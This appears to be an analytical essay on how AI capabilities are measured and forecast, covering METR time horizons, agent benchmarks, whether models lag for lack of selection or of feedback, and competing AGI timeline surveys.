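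Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's latest tests, some of which require judgement. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

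According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents working inside the company rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI measured its own products, and the human times are estimates.

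On long office tasks, agents usually fail to complete the whole job. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test that covers eleven fields and gives an agent up to eight hours per task by default. The best model completed 12% of the tasks, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. One finance task involves a company takeover, and the agent must search about 2,000 files for the relevant facts. Agents do better on everyday jobs such as shopping and budgeting. On OpenAI's own test of these, GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, up from 49.3% for a model released nine months earlier, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Neither article gives a human score, so these results don't show how machines compare with people.

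Machines have passed people at some physical tasks but not others. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which set 50 household jobs for a simulated robot, the winning program scored about 26%. People steering the same robot by remote control had completed the jobs to provide training examples. Robots may have improved since. Driverless cars have done better. In a 2025 study by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles. The baseline was an average of human drivers in the same cities, including drunk and tired ones, rather than the best drivers.

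### Time horizons

METR's time horizon puts very different tasks on one scale. Most of the 50% horizons below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR obtained that figure with a new set of tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
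|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

In 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months.

Estimates of the longest time horizons are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve most of the hardest tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR's new task set includes much longer tasks to address this.

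The human baseline is also weaker for long tasks. METR paid people extra for speed or success, stopped them after eight hours, and averaged the times of those who succeeded, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Even measured times depend on who did the work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, points out that an expert in a task's field can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR timed.

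In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares these horizons with the companies' internal data. He calculates that on real research tasks, agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 and 33 times as long. Both sets of figures are 80% horizons, which are always shorter than 50% horizons. Part of the gap arises because task length is measured by how long people take, and employees, who know their own systems, work faster than METR's testers. The rest probably comes from differences between the tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: software scores every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes.

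### Selection or feedback

This pattern has two plausible explanations. Machines may lag where a task requires picking the right skills and facts for the situation, an ability the popular argument treats as central to intelligence. Or they may lag where feedback is scarce, because developers cannot easily train a model on work whose quality nobody can quickly measure.

Several results support the selection explanation. Models did well on GDPval, an earlier OpenAI test in which each task came with all the necessary details. They mostly fail on GDPx, where they must find the details themselves, though its tasks differ in other ways too. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents struggled more with stringing steps together than with the skills needed for any one step. ARC-AGI-3 is more direct evidence, because the same model scored 37 points higher once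 better software managed its context. But that result also shows that engineers can improve selection without improving the model.

Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026) adds some evidence from teamwork. It describes a game in which players tied together by a virtual rope have to cross obstacles. Human teams won 84% of their games and teams of AI models won 14%. A lack of feedback during the game is unlikely to explain the AI teams' results, since a player who makes a mistake falls. However, human teams played only 25 games, compared with 800 for AI teams, and Skillprint sells this kind of evaluation. Language models may also be too slow or too unpractised at controlling a moving character.

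The evidence for the feedback explanation is broader. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks without such checks. The best way to separate the two explanations is to look at tasks that are hard in only one of these ways. The classification below is rough.

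| Task | Requires much selection? | Quick, reliable check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Success, with a person's guidance |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Yes | From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Less | No | Below people |
| Designing useful AI evaluations | Yes | No | No useful designs |

Claude helped to find a long proof, which required choosing among an enormous number of possible steps. Models judge philosophical arguments worse than people do, even though such an argument fits on a few pages and there are no files to search. Both cases favour the feedback explanation. OpenAI's code for running finished models fits this explanation less well, because programmers can test the code and agents still fail at three quarters of the work on it. The relevant facts may be scattered across a large system that only the company's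 engineers know.

The two difficulties also tend to occur together. To train a model to search 2,000 files for the facts that matter, developers need many such collections and a reliable way to grade the results, and both are expensive to make. If this is why models fail at GDPx, their poor selection is partly a result of scarce feedback and should improve as companies build more realistic training tasks. If models still failed after extensive training on such tasks, the selection explanation would look much stronger.

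### Forecasts

Forecasts of when machines will surpass people at nearly all mental work differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, defines AGI by lists of tests instead. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people, assuming that scientific progress continued without major disruption.

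| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI (July 2026) | One system passes a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and masters an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI (July 2026) | One system passes harder tests and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | AGI as defined above | 2047 |
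| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | AGI as defined above | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, tasks (2023) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations (2023) | Machines can be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and its experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. An expert with exactly these views would give a 50% overall chance that AGI had arrived only once the chance under that assumption reached 62.5% (0.5/0.8), some time after 2050.

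Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. A system could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be worse than a good lawyer or architect. Wording also matters, even when the meaning hardly changes. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better could also do every occupation, yet AI Impacts' respondents gave a date for occupations 69 years later than their date for tasks. That gap cannot reflect a real belief about technology, and it suggests that any single date from such a survey is unreliable.

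Some of the disagreement is real, however, and concerns whether AI will speed up its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project and lead author of its *AI 2027* scenario, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that people who worry about AI takeover have generally shifted towards such dates, though most still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

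Much of the recent alarm comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. People still directed the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that its index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real gain. If scarce feedback holds AI back, faster gains on such tasks are weak evidence that machines will soon surpass people at everything else.

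Forecasting panels have often underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The institute thinks its current median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, also underestimated it. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she already thought this forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), and by November METR's estimate was about a working week.

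Forecasts of practical ability, by contrast, have been too high. Under the original *AI 2027* forecast, agents would by now be completing software tasks that take people several months. Naam calculates that such tasks are more than 100 times as long as the real tasks agents can reliably do. If the length of tasks agents can do doubled every four months, a hundredfold gap would close in a little over two years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, the length of task completed with 80% reliability, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied.
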